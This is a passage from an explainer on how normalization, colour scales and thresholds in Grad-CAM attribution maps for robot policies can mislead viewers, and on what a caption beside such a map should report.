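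### Display choices that change the conclusion

**Normalization.** Most software stretches each map to the full colour range. Suppose a policy responds strongly to the scene in one frame and hardly at all in the next:

| | Handle | Shadow | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, raw scores | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Frame 2, raw scores | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| Either frame, divided by its own maximum | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
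| Frame 2, divided by the maximum of both frames | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

When each map is scaled separately, the two look identical, even though every score in the second is a hundred times smaller. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one scale for a whole set of maps, set by the 99th percentile of all scores. A shared scale makes sense only if the frames share a method and a target score. The lidar study rescaled every time step separately, so some object would have had a thick outline even if the policy barely reacted to its surroundings.

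The common "jet" colour scale runs from blue through green and yellow to red, and its changes of hue can look like boundaries even where the scores change gradually. *FM-G-CAM* (2023) describes the "viridis" scale as less confusing, but this is an opinion, not a test result. Signed scores need a different scale, with a neutral colour at zero, one colour for positive scores and another for negative scores, so that evidence for a left turn does not look like evidence for a right turn.

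Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps captured the object in a photograph. Each person saw one format (masks, contour lines or heat maps), in nine versions per image with different thresholds or colour ranges. When the overlap between map and object was 0.1 higher, people accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heat maps but only 0.4 more of the masks. They were also more forgiving of maps that spread beyond the object than of maps that covered too little of it. A designer can therefore make the same map more convincing by changing how it is drawn.

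Blurring a speckled pixel map makes it easier to read, but it can merge a handle with the shadow beside it. Drawing the grid cells of a coarse Grad-CAM map as plain squares, at least as an option, shows viewers how imprecise the map's locations are.

*SIR* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for four steps of a robot closing a drawer. The highlight moves between the arm, the gripper and the drawer with its counter, and over the whole run it covers nearly the entire image. A reader who saw only one frame might conclude that the policy relies on the gripper. *SIR* judges these maps ineffective for interpreting the model, but some of the movement could reflect real changes in what the policy uses, because it may need different inputs at different stages. A graph of each object's total Grad-CAM score over time, on one fixed scale, would show these changes better than a few frames or an average over the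 run.

### What to state beside the map

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a study of VLA models, is a good example for engineers. For each attention result, it lists which tokens the attention runs between, what the average covers, which frame and patches were used, and how the values were normalized. An attribution map needs the same information, along with its target score.

For the wrong-cup failure, a caption with made-up numbers could read:

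> This Grad-CAM map is meant to explain why the arm moved towards the grey cup and not the mug. It shows frame 41 of 120, where the arm changed direction. The map has a 16 by 16 grid, and its layer was chosen before the failure. Red areas favour the cup, blue areas favour the mug, and white areas favour neither. All frames share one colour scale, from −0.8 to 0.8, and the strongest score here is 0.6. Covering the cup's handle in this frame lowered the target score by 70%, compared with an average of 5% for random areas of the same size. This has not yet been tested with the robot running.

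If nobody has tested the highlighted region, the caption should also state that, because viewers otherwise tend to take the colours as proof.

An operator who has seconds to decide needs less information about the attribution method and more about the robot's record. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gave participants three kinds of information that an attribution map doesn't contain: the robot's estimate of its chance of success, its past results on a similar task, and the ways it had failed or might fail. For the mug task, the display could add that the robot picked the right object in 17 of its last 20 attempts and took a similar-looking cup in the other three.
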